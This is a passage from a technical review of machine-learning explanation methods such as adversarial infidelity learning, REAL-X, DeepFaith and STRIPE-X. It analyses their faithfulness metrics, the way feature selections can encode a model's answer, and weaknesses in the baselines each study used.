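All of this assumes that the adversary finds any information the unselected features contain. As in L2X, a network's prediction loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information. Raising that bound is safe for the selected features, but lowering it for the unselected ones doesn't guarantee that they carry less information. *CLUB* (2020) calls lower bounds inconsistent with minimising mutual information and proposes an upper bound instead. In the example with two copies, if the adversary got stuck predicting a probability of one half, U would appear to contain no information even though it included x2.

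Something similar happened in practice when Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to recover attributes such as the writer's race from the network's internal representation. The adversary stayed near chance throughout training, but an attacker trained afterwards still recovered some of the information. *LEACE* (2023), which removes information by linear algebra instead, cites this result as a reason to distrust adversarial removal. In AIL, the explainer can hide whole features but cannot rewrite them, so it has fewer ways to fool an adversary than Elazar and Goldberg's classifiers had. The same precaution still applies, which is to freeze the explainer after training and train a new adversary from scratch on the features it leaves out.

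### A fixed number of features

Like L2X, AIL uses the same user-chosen k for every input. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) identify this as a key limitation of L2X. In one of their examples, a café's profit depends on coffee and hot chocolate sales when the temperature is below 20°C, and on coffee, iced coffee and iced tea sales when it is warmer. Temperature matters every day, so three features matter on cold days and four on warm ones. Setting k = 4 therefore forces an irrelevant feature into the explanation of a cold day, while k = 3 leaves a relevant feature out of the explanation of a warm day.

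An adversary does not fix the first problem. If y depends on x1 alone and k is 2, the second feature selected must be noise, and the objective has the same value whichever noise feature is chosen. The explainer's scores might still rank x1 far above the noise feature, but the objective does not require this because it depends only on which features are selected.

Setting k too small does more harm, because the adversary's predictions may no longer help distinguish between selections. Suppose the earlier example has a third copy, so that x1, x2 and x3 all equal y and x4 is noise, and k is still 2. Selecting two copies leaves the third for the adversary, which then predicts perfectly, so the objective is 1 − 1 = 0. Selecting one copy and the noise feature also scores 0, a tie that the adversary broke when there were only two copies. A reader cannot tell from the result whether one of the two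 selected features is noise.

Long texts often repeat the evidence for the model's output. A favourable film review may praise the film in a dozen places, and ten selected words cannot cover them all. The adversary can then predict the output from the unselected words, almost regardless of which ten were selected, so its loss varies little between good and mediocre selections.

A small k also encourages the explainer to encode information in its choice of features. On a warm day with k = 3, it can leave out temperature and select the three relevant drinks. On a cold day it selects temperature, coffee and hot chocolate. The approximator can infer from the selected drinks whether the day is warm or cold, so its predictions remain as accurate, even though half of the explanations omit the feature that determines which drinks matter. On warm days the adversary receives the temperature but not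 the relevant drinks, so it predicts the profit poorly. Its loss therefore stays high, and the explainer is not penalized for omitting temperature.

INVASE avoids a fixed k by penalizing each selected feature, and Ellinson and colleagues do the same with a continuous mask. An adversary could be combined with such a penalty, and Yu and colleagues' limit on length already partly does this. The penalty has to be set by hand, and its size determines how much information may be left in the unselected features. With three copies and w = 1, a penalty of less than half a bit per feature would make selecting all of them worthwhile, since selecting all three instead of none raises the objective from −1 to 1 before the penalty.

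## What adversarial infidelity learning achieved in its experiments

An adversary can fail just because it is weak, so a fair test of AIL needs models that took no part in its training. Liang and colleagues used two: the given model and an approximator that they retrained on the finished explainer's selections.

### Four scores from two judges

Each score is the percentage of test inputs on which a judge, given only part of the input, reaches the same answer as the model being explained did from the whole input.

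- FS-M: the given model receives only the selected features. High is good.
- FU-M: the given model receives only the unselected features. Low is good.
- FS-A: the retrained approximator receives only the selected features. High is good.
- FU-A: the retrained approximator receives only the unselected features. Low is good.

FS-M is the sufficiency test that Chen and colleagues had used for L2X. FU-M is close to comprehensiveness, but it counts changed answers instead of measuring how far the output falls. FU-A is the check that Elazar and Goldberg's result makes necessary.

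The approximator's scores matter because the given model's scores can fail to reveal a code. Suppose the worked example uses the earlier code, which selects x2 when the output is 3 and x1 otherwise, and the approximator always makes the best possible guess.

| Selection | FS-M | FS-A | FU-M | FU-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, always x1 | 75 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| k = 1, the code | 75 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
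| k = 2, always x1 and x2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

FS-M and FU-M are the same for the code and the honest selection of x1. The code shows up only in the approximator's scores, as an FS-A well above FS-M and a raised FU-A. (Half of all outputs are 0, so a judge with no information still scores 50.)

### Ten words from a film review

Liang and colleagues tested AIL on IMDB reviews, MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), ImageNet photographs and data from a mobile game, with 20 repetitions. The baselines included VIBI, SHAP (a sampling estimate of Shapley values) and an explanation fitted to minimise INFD. On IMDB, each method selected ten words per review.

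| Method | FS-M | FU-M | FU-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIL | 98.48 | 59.05 | 81.83 |
| VIBI | 90.79 | 80.36 | 82.57 |

AIL did clearly better on both tests that use the given model. Removing the ten words it selected changed the model's answer in about 41 per cent of reviews, compared with about 20 per cent for VIBI's words. AIL's FU-M of 59 is not far above the 50 expected by chance with two equally common classes. This is good evidence that the model depends on the words AIL selects.

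The results in the last column are much less impressive. A new network could still predict the model's answer from the unselected words about 82 per cent of the time, and AIL improved on VIBI by less than one percentage point. The adversary is meant to reduce this accuracy, but deleting ten words from a long review is not enough to lower it much.

In these experiments, AIL screens out unimportant features only in the sense that the words it leaves out are mostly unimportant to the given model once the ten selected words are removed. The left-out words are still quite informative about the model's answer.

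### What the adversary contributed

Liang and colleagues also trained the explainer on IMDB without the adversary.

| Version | FS-M | FS-A | FU-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 78.31 | 99.33 | 94.42 |
| With the adversary | 98.48 | above 98 | 81.83 |

The first row shows the same pattern as the code in the worked example. The approximator was almost perfect on the selected words, but the given model, which was not trained on the explainer's masks, reproduced its original answer only 78 per cent of the time. The unselected words also revealed far more about the answer than VIBI's did, as would be expected if the positions of the blanks gave it away.

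Encoding is a likelier cause of the 21-point gap between FS-A and FS-M than the given model's unfamiliarity with blanked reviews. The approximator was trained on blanked reviews and the given model was not, but the given model still performs well on equally blanked reviews in the second row, so unfamiliarity can't explain most of the gap.

This is the best evidence in the paper that AIL does something useful. It also suggests that the adversary serves a different purpose, which is to undo the kind of damage that L2X suffered on IMDB when its explainer received the model's output. The adversary lowers FU-A by more than 12 points, but only to about the level that VIBI reaches without one.

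The scores cannot show whether the mask still encodes any of the answer. The 81.83 per cent could come entirely from leftover words such as "enjoyed", or partly from the positions of the blanks. Training a network to predict the answer from the mask alone would show whether those positions reveal it.

### Pictures, where screening failed

On the image datasets, the retrained approximator recovered the output from the unselected pixels almost every time, with an FU-A of 99.70 per cent on MNIST and 99.65 per cent on Fashion-MNIST.

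The adversary had a weight of 0.001 on MNIST, so it could hardly influence the explainer. The MNIST figure is therefore unsurprising, and good scores on the selected pixels there are no evidence that adversarial training helps. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the weight was 1, as on IMDB, and the result was just as bad.

Redundancy is probably the main reason. A shirt with some of its pixels missing still looks like a shirt, and the outline of the missing part may reveal what was there. If so, any selection of that size would leave nearly all the information behind, and FU-A could not distinguish a good explainer from a poor one. Selecting pixels at random would be a useful control. If FU-A were still near 99, the task would be impossible, but a much lower value would suggest that the training had failed.

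### People guessing from the selected words

In the human test, 20 company employees guessed the sentiment of 500 reviews from the ten selected words. Their accuracy was 92.98 per cent with AIL's words and 84.33 per cent with VIBI's.

This result supports the view that the adversary led the explainer to select words for their content, because people reading a list of words cannot easily decode a private signal between two networks. The result does not show that the model used those words, because any selector that picked strong opinion words would do well on the test, whichever model it was meant to explain.

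### How strong the baselines were

Some of AIL's lead on IMDB comes from implausibly weak baselines. SHAP scored close to chance, and the INFD minimiser also scored very low.

Both methods fit one score per word by regression, and a review in this dataset can have 400 words. With fewer altered reviews than words, many different lists of scores fit the data equally well, so the ten highest may be mostly noise. Liang and colleagues do not report how many samples SHAP used. There is also no particular reason to expect an INFD minimiser fitted to small changes or a few deletions to find ten words that work when the other 390 are blank.

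SHAP has done better than chance on text elsewhere. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares explanations with random attributions on SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences. SHAP's infidelity, by that paper's own score, was almost half that of random attributions, even on an untrained network. Sentences are easier to explain than whole reviews and the score is not FS-M, but the contrast suggests that the SHAP baseline on IMDB had too few samples.

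VIBI is a more serious competitor, although its results also vary widely between studies. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation*, ran the same kind of test on IMDB with ten words and a different classifier, a recurrent network. VIBI's agreement with the classifier was 56.80 per cent, compared with 90.79 in the AIL experiments, and nearly a third of the words it selected were punctuation or function words such as "the". L2X scored 84.80 and LIME 79.00. Vo and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best setting, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for VIBI's low score. An eight-point margin over VIBI on one classifier is therefore weak evidence of the margin on another.

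### Higher agreement without an adversary

AIM, the method Vo and colleagues propose, reached 99.62 per cent on the same test. It trains three networks together and has no adversary on the unselected words.

1. A selector gives each word a probability of being kept, and random draws from these probabilities produce masked copies of the review.
2. An explainer gives each word one score per class. Adding up the scores of the kept words has to reproduce the given model's answer to the masked copy.
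3. An approximator predicts the answer to the full review from the kept words, as in L2X, which steers the selector towards informative words.

In the second step, unlike in AIL, the given model runs on altered inputs throughout training. The final explanation comes from the explainer's scores, which have to match what the given model does with the masked text, so a code that only a trained approximator can decode is of little use. AIM's training objective is also very close to the test used to evaluate it, so a high test score was to be expected.

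AIM also did well when its selected words were removed. Masking the ten words it chose lowered the log-odds of the original answer by 7.53 on average, compared with 2.92 for L2X and 0.09 for VIBI. A fall of 7.53 divides the odds by roughly 1,900. But Vo and colleagues did not train a new network on the leftover words, so AIM has no FU-A to compare with AIL's. Comparing AIM's 99.62 with AIL's 98.48 is not fair either, because the classifiers were different.

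In the human test, 30 students judged each of 50 reviews from ten words and could say they were undecided. When they did decide, they were right 90.10 per cent of the time with AIM, 84.13 with LIME and 83.03 with L2X. They were undecided on 8.41, 19.22 and 12.22 per cent of reviews respectively. If undecided answers count as wrong, accuracy falls to roughly 83, 68 and 73 per cent, which puts LIME behind L2X.

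Another result from AIM affects how to interpret AIL's FS-M. Because AIM scores words separately for each class, Vo and colleagues could select the ten best words for either class, regardless of the classifier's original answer. Given the words selected for the first class, the classifier returned that class for 98.09 per cent of reviews. The figure for the second class was 98.96 per cent, and the two selections shared hardly any words. So almost every review contains a set of ten words that this classifier labels positive and another ten that it labels negative. Vo and colleagues present this as a promising basis for counterfactual explanations.

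It also shows that a high FS-M proves little. If ten words can produce either answer on their own, ten words that produce the right answer may not be the ones that decided it in the full review. AIL's FU-M of 59.05 is better evidence of which words decided the answer than its FS-M of 98.48, because FU-M is measured by removing the selected words and leaving the rest of the review intact.

### After 2020

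More than six years after the paper came out, no later study appears to have independently replicated AIL's results, reused the method, or tested it against newer explainers. Vo and colleagues compared AIM with L2X and VIBI but not with AIL. The IMDB findings, including the important ablation, therefore rest on one group's experiments with one classifier.

Later work has continued the wider idea of training an explainer for faithfulness. *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (2026) trains a generator called OPeX to write explanations that help people predict what a model will do in new situations. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a measure for pictures that covers both the sufficiency and the necessity of the highlighted information, much as the FS and FU scores do together.

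### DeepFaith and its ten metrics

In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried to optimise for ten faithfulness metrics at once. Four of the metrics correlate summed scores with changes in output, and the other six remove or restore features in order of importance.

1. Run up to 14 existing explanation methods on each input.
2. Discard near-duplicates among the resulting explanations.
3. Score the rest on all ten metrics, and discard any that falls in roughly the bottom 13 to 22 per cent on any of them.
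4. Train a network to imitate the surviving explanations.
5. Gradually replace imitation with a second goal, which is a high correlation between the summed scores of random subsets and the changes in output when those subsets are removed.

The last step turns Ancona and colleagues' test into a training objective, which does not work well by itself. On IMDB with a Transformer classifier, the explainer's average correlation on such a test was 0.023 when it was trained for correlation alone, 0.058 for imitation alone, and 0.162 for both. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning for Highly Faithful Explainability*, a later presentation of the method, that the correlation loss oscillates severely without imitation. Imitation thus has the same role as gradient × input in AIL's warm start.

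Unlike AIL's explainer, which also receives the model's output, the finished explainer needs only the input. It takes about 3 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph on one classifier, while LIME took 121.

The 2026 presentation states that one set of explanations is optimal on all ten metrics. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes that some list of scores has the best possible correlation for every collection of subsets, but such a list need not exist, and there is none in the worked example. Removing x1, x2, or both lowers the output by 3, 1 and 3 respectively, so a perfect correlation over these three removals requires a score of zero for x2. Removing x2 lowers the output by 1 and removing x3 lowers it by 0, so a perfect correlation over those two removals requires x2 to score higher than x3. Meeting both requirements would take a negative score for x3, which DeepFaith does not allow. Interactions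 between features rule out a common optimum here, just as they ruled out a perfect list under Sensitivity-n.

Guo and colleagues compared methods by their average rank over the ten metrics on 12 combinations of dataset and model. DeepFaith came first on ten of the combinations and tied for first on the other two. However, Guo and colleagues had used the same ten metrics to filter DeepFaith's training data. Three of the metrics also amount to one test, so a method that does well on it gets credit three times. One averages the fall in output as features are removed in order, another averages the output that remains, and a third is almost the same as the first. On retinal scans with one classifier, scores on the first two add up to about 1 for every method.

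DeepFaith did much worse on the metric labelled "infidelity". Guo and colleagues compute this metric as a correlation, so higher is better and it doesn't reflect the overall size of the scores. On text, DeepFaith was never the best of the nine methods.

| Text and classifier | DeepFaith's average rank | DeepFaith's "infidelity" correlation | Best method's | DeepFaith's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
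| IMDB, recurrent | 2.3 | 0.038 | 0.324 | 8th |
| IMDB, Transformer | 2.1 | 0.047 | 0.308 | 8th |
| News topics, recurrent | 2.9 | 0.275 | 0.434 | 5th |
| News topics, Transformer | 2.7 | 0.082 | 0.290 | 9th |

This is odd because the second training goal is nearly the same quantity. Training used 20 random subsets per text, which may be too few for the explainer to learn from.

The baselines raise the same doubts as AIL's baselines. LIME and KernelSHAP had only 10 samples each, for pictures divided into 196 patches and texts of up to 500 tokens. The baseline results on two tabular datasets look even more doubtful. One metric used on them removes a single feature at a time, which is also how occlusion computes its scores, so occlusion should have a correlation close to 1. Its correlations were −0.171 and 0.168, while DeepFaith's were 0.788 and 0.961. Occlusion's low correlations seem more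 likely to come from a mismatch in how features were removed or in which output was explained. Guo and colleagues suggest instead that the baselines' procedures are too complex for such simple models, but occlusion is one of the simplest methods.

The appendix also gives identical results for ImageNet photographs with one classifier and retinal scans with another, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

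## Selections that give away the answer, 2021 to 2024

Liang and colleagues' scores could not show whether AIL's masks still encoded the model's answer. A year later, in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a mask can encode when an explainer trains together with the approximator that takes its selections as input, as in L2X and INVASE. They also proposed a test for this encoding and a way to train explainers that avoids it.

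### One selected feature can name the class

Suppose the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training objective penalizes every selected feature. Jethani and colleagues prove that a jointly trained explainer and approximator then do best when the explainer selects at most one feature per input. The explainer itself classifies the input and selects the first feature for the first class, the second feature for the second class, and so on. The approximator only has to learn which feature stands for which class. Selecting more features would increase the penalty without improving the predictions. The proof assumes that a mask token, a value no real feature can take, replaces the unselected features, so the approximator can always identify the remaining feature.

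A similar code works when the input leaves the class uncertain. Each mask then stands for a set of probabilities, such as 70 per cent for a 3 and 30 per cent for an 8. A picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there are more than 300,000 possible masks that select at most two of them.

L2X learned to encode the answer in its choice of pixel. When it could select only one pixel per digit, its approximator was right 96.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network that received the whole picture. An independent evaluator that received the same single pixels was right 11.4 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

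The choice of one pixel came from Jethani and colleagues' tuning rule, which picked, for each method, the setting that selected the fewest features while keeping accuracy within five percentage points of the full-picture network's. If a method can learn a code, this rule tends to pick the setting where accuracy depends most on the code. The result therefore shows L2X close to its worst, but also why accuracy is a poor guide to how many features an explainer needs.

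### Features that decide which other features matter

The 2021 paper's other main lemma concerns features that only determine which other features the model uses, as temperature did in the café example. Suppose an outcome depends on x1 and x2 when x11 is negative, and on x3 to x6 otherwise. A jointly trained explainer can select x1 and x2 in the first case and x3 to x6 in the second, so the selection itself encodes the sign of x11 for the approximator. Leaving out x11 means selecting one fewer feature with no loss of accuracy, so the best solution never selects it. The lemma covers any decision tree whose branches end in different sets of features.

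In an example from Jethani and colleagues, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk of death. An explanation that showed only the chosen image would omit the troponin result, which was the reason for choosing it.

The worked example, f(x) = 2·x1 + x1·x2 with features of 0 or 1, is also a small tree. When x1 is 0, the output is 0 whatever x2 is. When x1 is 1, the output is 2 or 3, depending on x2. An explainer that selects the features the output depends on would always select x1 and would add x2 when x1 is 1, for an average of 1.5 features. A jointly trained explainer can instead select nothing when x1 is 0 and only x2 when x1 is 1. It then selects half a feature on average, and the approximator can still get every output right. Any penalty on the number of selected features favours this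 solution, even though it never selects x1, the most important feature in the model.

### EVAL-X and REAL-X

EVAL-X, the independent evaluator in the digit test, works as follows.

1. Take a training input and its label, and toss a fair coin for each feature.
2. Replace the features that come up tails with the mask token.
3. Train the evaluator to predict the label from what remains, with new inputs and new coin tosses each time.
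4. Freeze the evaluator. To score an explainer, mask the features it left out and record how well the evaluator predicts the label.

The coin tosses are independent of the input, so during training the masks carry no information about the label, and the evaluator can only learn from the visible values. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it learns the probability of each label given any subset of the features. Bai and colleagues' random attention pretraining relies on the same principle.

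A single network has to learn to handle every subset of features. With 11 features, there are 2,048 subsets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate model for each one as a check. EVAL-X scored the explainers too low by at most 0.027 in AUROC (a measure of how well predictions separate two classes, where 0.5 is chance). Both methods ranked REAL-X first on all three datasets but ordered L2X and INVASE differently on one. This check is impossible for pictures. Coin tosses leave about 392 of a digit's 784 pixels visible, so the evaluator almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. Later work found that explainers can also inflate their EVAL-X scores.

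REAL-X turns the evaluator into a training method. It trains an approximator on random masks, just like EVAL-X, and trains the explainer against it:

1. The explainer gives each feature a probability of selection and draws a mask from these probabilities.
2. The approximator predicts the label from the selected features.
3. The explainer learns to raise the log-probability of the correct label, minus a penalty λ for each selected feature.

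The approximator is not trained on the explainer's masks, so it cannot learn what a particular mask stands for. In the worked example, the approximator now cannot determine whether x1 is 0 or 1 when x1 is hidden. If λ is less than one bit, REAL-X does best by making the honest selection, which always includes x1 and adds x2 when x1 is 1.

These experiments used the true label as the target. To explain a given model, one would train EVAL-X and REAL-X on the model's outputs instead. Even then, they would measure only what features reveal about the output, as AIL does, so they could not distinguish a feature the model uses from an unused copy of it.

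### Synthetic data, digits and chest X-rays

Jethani and colleagues built BASE-X, which optimises the same way as REAL-X but trains both networks together, to check that any improvement came from the separate training and not from the optimiser. They compared the methods on three synthetic datasets of 11 independent features, where the sign of x11 decides which group of other features sets the odds of the outcome. Each cell below gives the percentages for the three datasets in order.

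| Method | x11 selected | Important features found | Selected features that were unimportant |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100, 100, 100 | 98.4, 96.7, 93.5 | 10.7, 6.3, 2.6 |
| BASE-X | 35.0, 24.5, 27.2 | 84.7, 75.6, 83.5 | 1.3, 1.6, 1.1 |
| INVASE | 41.1, 47.2, 37.6 | 80.6, 80.4, 86.3 | 1.3, 3.1, 1.1 |
| L2X | 24.3, 31.2, 61.5 | 78.5, 81.1, 81.0 | 22.0, 20.2, 19.0 |

The jointly trained methods selected x11 in 24 to 62 per cent of cases, although according to the lemma they should never select it. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X having to select a fixed number of features even when it needs fewer.

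EVAL-X accuracy was barely affected by the omission of x11. On the first dataset, it was 68.6 per cent for REAL-X and 68.5 per cent for BASE-X, even though BASE-X missed x11 in almost two-thirds of cases. The AUROC under EVAL-X differed slightly more, at 0.774 for REAL-X and 0.762 for BASE-X.

REAL-X also selected more unimportant features than INVASE and BASE-X, up to 10.7 per cent of its selections. Jethani and colleagues attributed this to requiring the approximator to predict well from random subsets. When Ellinson and colleagues ran REAL-X on the same kinds of data in 2026, the rates were higher, at 15, 9 and 4 per cent. On a simpler dataset where only x1 and x2 mattered, 9 per cent of REAL-X's selections were unimportant, while INVASE selected no unimportant features. So REAL-X reliably includes the branching feature but is worse at screening out features that don't matter.

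Ellinson and colleagues' method, Hide&Seek, keeps joint training but changes what the approximator receives. It replaces an unselected feature with a value drawn at random from that feature's values in the data, so a hidden feature looks like an ordinary one. The method learns a mask with values between 0 and 1 and mixes each feature with its random replacement in that proportion. Ellinson and colleagues prove that the mask cannot encode the answer if it contains only zeros and ones and the replacements follow the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Hide&Seek meets neither condition, because it uses fractional mask values and draws each replacement independently of the visible features.

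Hide&Seek still did well on the synthetic data. In the median run it found x11 in every case, compared with about 51 per cent for INVASE and 58 per cent for L2X, and at most 4 per cent of its selections were unimportant. It did worse on real credit-card records with artificial labels, where many features are strongly correlated. In the three settings with a branching feature, between 28 and 39 per cent of its selections were unimportant, about the same as for REAL-X and INVASE. In one setting without a branching feature, 26 per cent of its selections were unimportant, while INVASE was perfect.

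On the digits, the gap between each method's own accuracy and its accuracy under EVAL-X was far larger than on the synthetic data.

| Method | Accuracy with its own approximator | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |

BASE-X identified 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none at all, as the lemma implies. INVASE selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which seems to be a different problem. Jethani and colleagues interpret it as poor optimisation. A low EVAL-X score can therefore mean either that the selection encodes the answer or that it is just a bad selection.

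They also trained the methods on 5,000 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy was 75.0 per cent with its own approximator but 54.0 per cent under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3 to 51.7 per cent. With two roughly equal classes and 300 test images, neither EVAL-X figure is distinguishable from guessing. REAL-X was more accurate under EVAL-X, and its selections followed the edges of the heart.

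Two radiologists then ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Radiologists can't read a code that two networks learned together, so their ranking is further evidence that REAL-X's selections are informative in themselves. But the ranking measures plausibility to radiologists, and a network could detect an enlarged heart from signs they would not look for.

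### Hiding the evidence against a class

An explainer can also mislead without using a code. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) examines explanation methods that are given the class to explain, as most common methods are, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods score features by how much they favour that class, so the top-scoring features leave out the evidence against it.

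One example is a hospital discharge note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". Based on the full note, the patient might have a 55 per cent chance of readmission, but without the word "denies", the chance might appear to be 80 per cent. The reader can be misled without knowing any code, even though every word shown is in the note.

The 2023 paper's three lemmas show when this can happen.

When a method uses the true label to select features, the selected features can predict the label better, on average, than all the features together. Let u be a random number between 0 and 1, let v always be 0.5, and let the outcome be positive with probability (u + v)/2. When u is 0.2, a positive outcome has a probability of 0.35. If the outcome is positive anyway, the method hides u and shows v, which never changes, so the reader is left with the overall probability of 0.5. When u supports the actual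 outcome, the method shows u. The actual outcome therefore never looks less likely than it does from the full input, and it often looks more likely.

An explanation method that sees the answer before choosing which values to show can give the answer away through its choice. This is called label leakage, and EVAL-X does not catch it. Its evaluator gives the correct probability for each set of visible values but does not account for how the method chose them.

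Methods that use only the input cannot beat the full input on average, because whatever they select is a function of the input, and processing an input cannot add information about the label. This also holds for methods that explain the model's predicted class, since the prediction is computed from the input.

Methods that explain the predicted class can still make that class look too likely on particular inputs. In the proof, u is 1 with probability 0.8 and v is 1 with probability 0.5. The predicted class is certain when u = 1 and v = 0, and has probability 0.5 otherwise. The method shows u when u is 1, and v when u is 0.

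| u, v | Feature shown | Probability from all features | Probability from the feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | u | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | u | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | v | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0 | v | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first and last rows, a reader would be too confident. When the rows are weighted by how often they occur, the feature shown gives the predicted class an average probability of 0.74, but the class's real average is 0.70.

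### Explanations that preserve all the probabilities

Jethani and colleagues recommend distribution-aware methods, which select features that keep the probabilities of all the classes close to those from the full input. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. In the first row of the table, a distribution-aware method would show v, which gives the same probabilities as the full input and so a divergence of zero, rather than u, which gives a divergence of about 0.21 bits.

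REAL-X already works this way. The 2023 paper adds two methods. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values for the reduction in divergence instead of for the probability of one class, and FastSHAP-KL trains a network to output those values in one pass.

The researchers compared these three methods with seven that explain a single class. The tasks were to detect a heart-rhythm abnormality from electrocardiograms, to grade diabetic eye disease from retinal images, and to predict readmission within 30 days from discharge notes. The researchers evaluated the explanations with a network trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X. They gave it growing shares of the top-scoring features and averaged the log-likelihood of the true label.

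When the single-class methods received the true label, many scored better with a subset of the features than with all the features, on all three datasets. An imperfect evaluator could cause the same pattern. The distribution-aware methods provide a rough control, since they cannot leak the label on average and any excess they show must come from the evaluator. FastSHAP-KL on the retinal images and SHAP-KL on the notes scored slightly higher than the full input did, but by a smaller margin than the single-class methods. Leakage therefore seems to account for most of the single-class methods' excess.

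The advantage mostly disappears when the single-class methods explain the predicted class, as they would in ordinary use. Scores closer to zero are better. On the electrocardiograms, REAL-X scored −0.068 and Grad-CAM, a single-class method for image networks, scored −0.069. On the notes, LIME scored −0.614 and SHAP-KL scored −0.618, while REAL-X failed to train at any of the five penalty settings the researchers tried.

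FastSHAP-KL had the best score on the retinal images, −1.400, but this test is hard to interpret. The test set had equal numbers of five disease grades, so giving each grade a probability of one fifth would score −1.609. Five of the ten methods did worse, including REAL-X at −1.879. This is probably because 73.5 per cent of the images in the original data were normal, so the evaluator learned to give that grade a high probability.

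Single-class explanations also have legitimate uses. For example, chemists who want to know which parts of a molecule make it more likely to kill a bacterium need evidence for one fixed class.

### A definition of encoding

The lemmas of 2021 describe particular codes but don't define encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define it in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. An explanation encodes if, among inputs that share the same values in the selected features, knowing whether the explainer selected exactly those features gives further information about the output. Let v be a set of features, x_v their values, and E_v an indicator that is 1 when the explainer selects v. The explanation encodes if, for selections that occur with positive probability, the output y depends on E_v given x_v.

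By this definition, a selection encodes only if the visible values do not already determine it and it adds information about the output. In the worked example, the mask of the honest selection reveals whether the output is 0, but so does the visible value of x1. The honest selection therefore does not encode, which seems right.

Puli and colleagues also call a score a weak detector if it gives its best possible value only to explanations that don't encode, and a strong detector if it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does.

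They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one. The best score requires showing everything relevant, and an explainer with a small budget may be unable to do that. Among explanations that fall short, one that encodes can come out ahead. Their score, STRIPE-X, therefore subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (the average information that E_v gives about y once x_v is known).

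For the worked example, the scores in bits are as follows, with α set to 20 as in the 2024 paper's experiments.

| Selection | EVAL-X | Information from the selection | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, plus x2 when x1 = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always x1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| x2 when the output is 3, otherwise x1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −10.5 |
| x2 when x1 = 1, otherwise nothing | −1 | 1 | −21 |
| Always x3 | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

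EVAL-X cannot separate the code in the third row from the non-encoding selection in the second, but STRIPE-X can. An explanation that doesn't encode always scores at least −H(y) under STRIPE-X, here −1.5, so a lower score is a sign of encoding.

In the last row, always selecting x3, which the model never uses, scores better than both codes, even though the code in the third row shows features that matter. A strong detector is therefore useful for rejecting explanations that encode, but when it ranks a non-encoding explanation above an encoding one, the ranking is a poor guide to which is more informative. The theorem also guarantees only that some α is large enough for a given pair of explanations, so a faint code could go undetected at α = 20. The score also depends on trained networks, whose errors can hide a code or make one appear where there is none.

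Puli and colleagues tested the scores on pictures made of four patches, where the colour of one patch decided which of two animal photographs set the label. Under EVAL-X, an explanation that showed the right photograph but hid the colour scored −0.41. An explanation that always showed the same photograph scored lower, at −0.61, although its selection could not give away the label. STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the first −0.87 and the second −0.61, so only the second was above the threshold of −0.69.

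When the researchers restricted REAL-X to one patch, it selected the encoding explanation for every picture. Its approximator had never trained on the explainer's masks, but the encoding explanation scores better under that limit. Training on random masks therefore prevents the approximator from learning to decode the label from the mask, but does not prevent the explainer from leaving out the feature that determined its selection.

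They found the same pattern in Llama 3, a language model from 2024. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film, followed by a sentence that either left the adjectives in place or swapped them. They then asked for the sentiment and every word the model had relied on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, against the same threshold of −0.69. The reviews all followed one artificial template, so the rate may not carry over to ordinary text.

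*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection to leak nothing. It shows that existing methods do not meet these conditions and proposes a new method, SUWR, that provably does.

### What this means for adversarial infidelity learning

AIL's explainer receives the given model's output, so it has the answer from the start. Since the model computes that output from the input, this is the predicted-class case of the 2023 lemmas. The selected features cannot outperform the full input on average, but they can make the model's answer look too certain on particular inputs. The rest of this analysis applies the later results to AIL's objective and does not come from any of these papers.

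At a weight of 1, the adversary removes the direct reward for a code in which the mask alone identifies the class. This protection depends on the mask giving the adversary information that the unselected pixels don't. On Fashion-MNIST, those pixels already revealed the model's answer almost every time, so the explainer faces almost no penalty for using a code.

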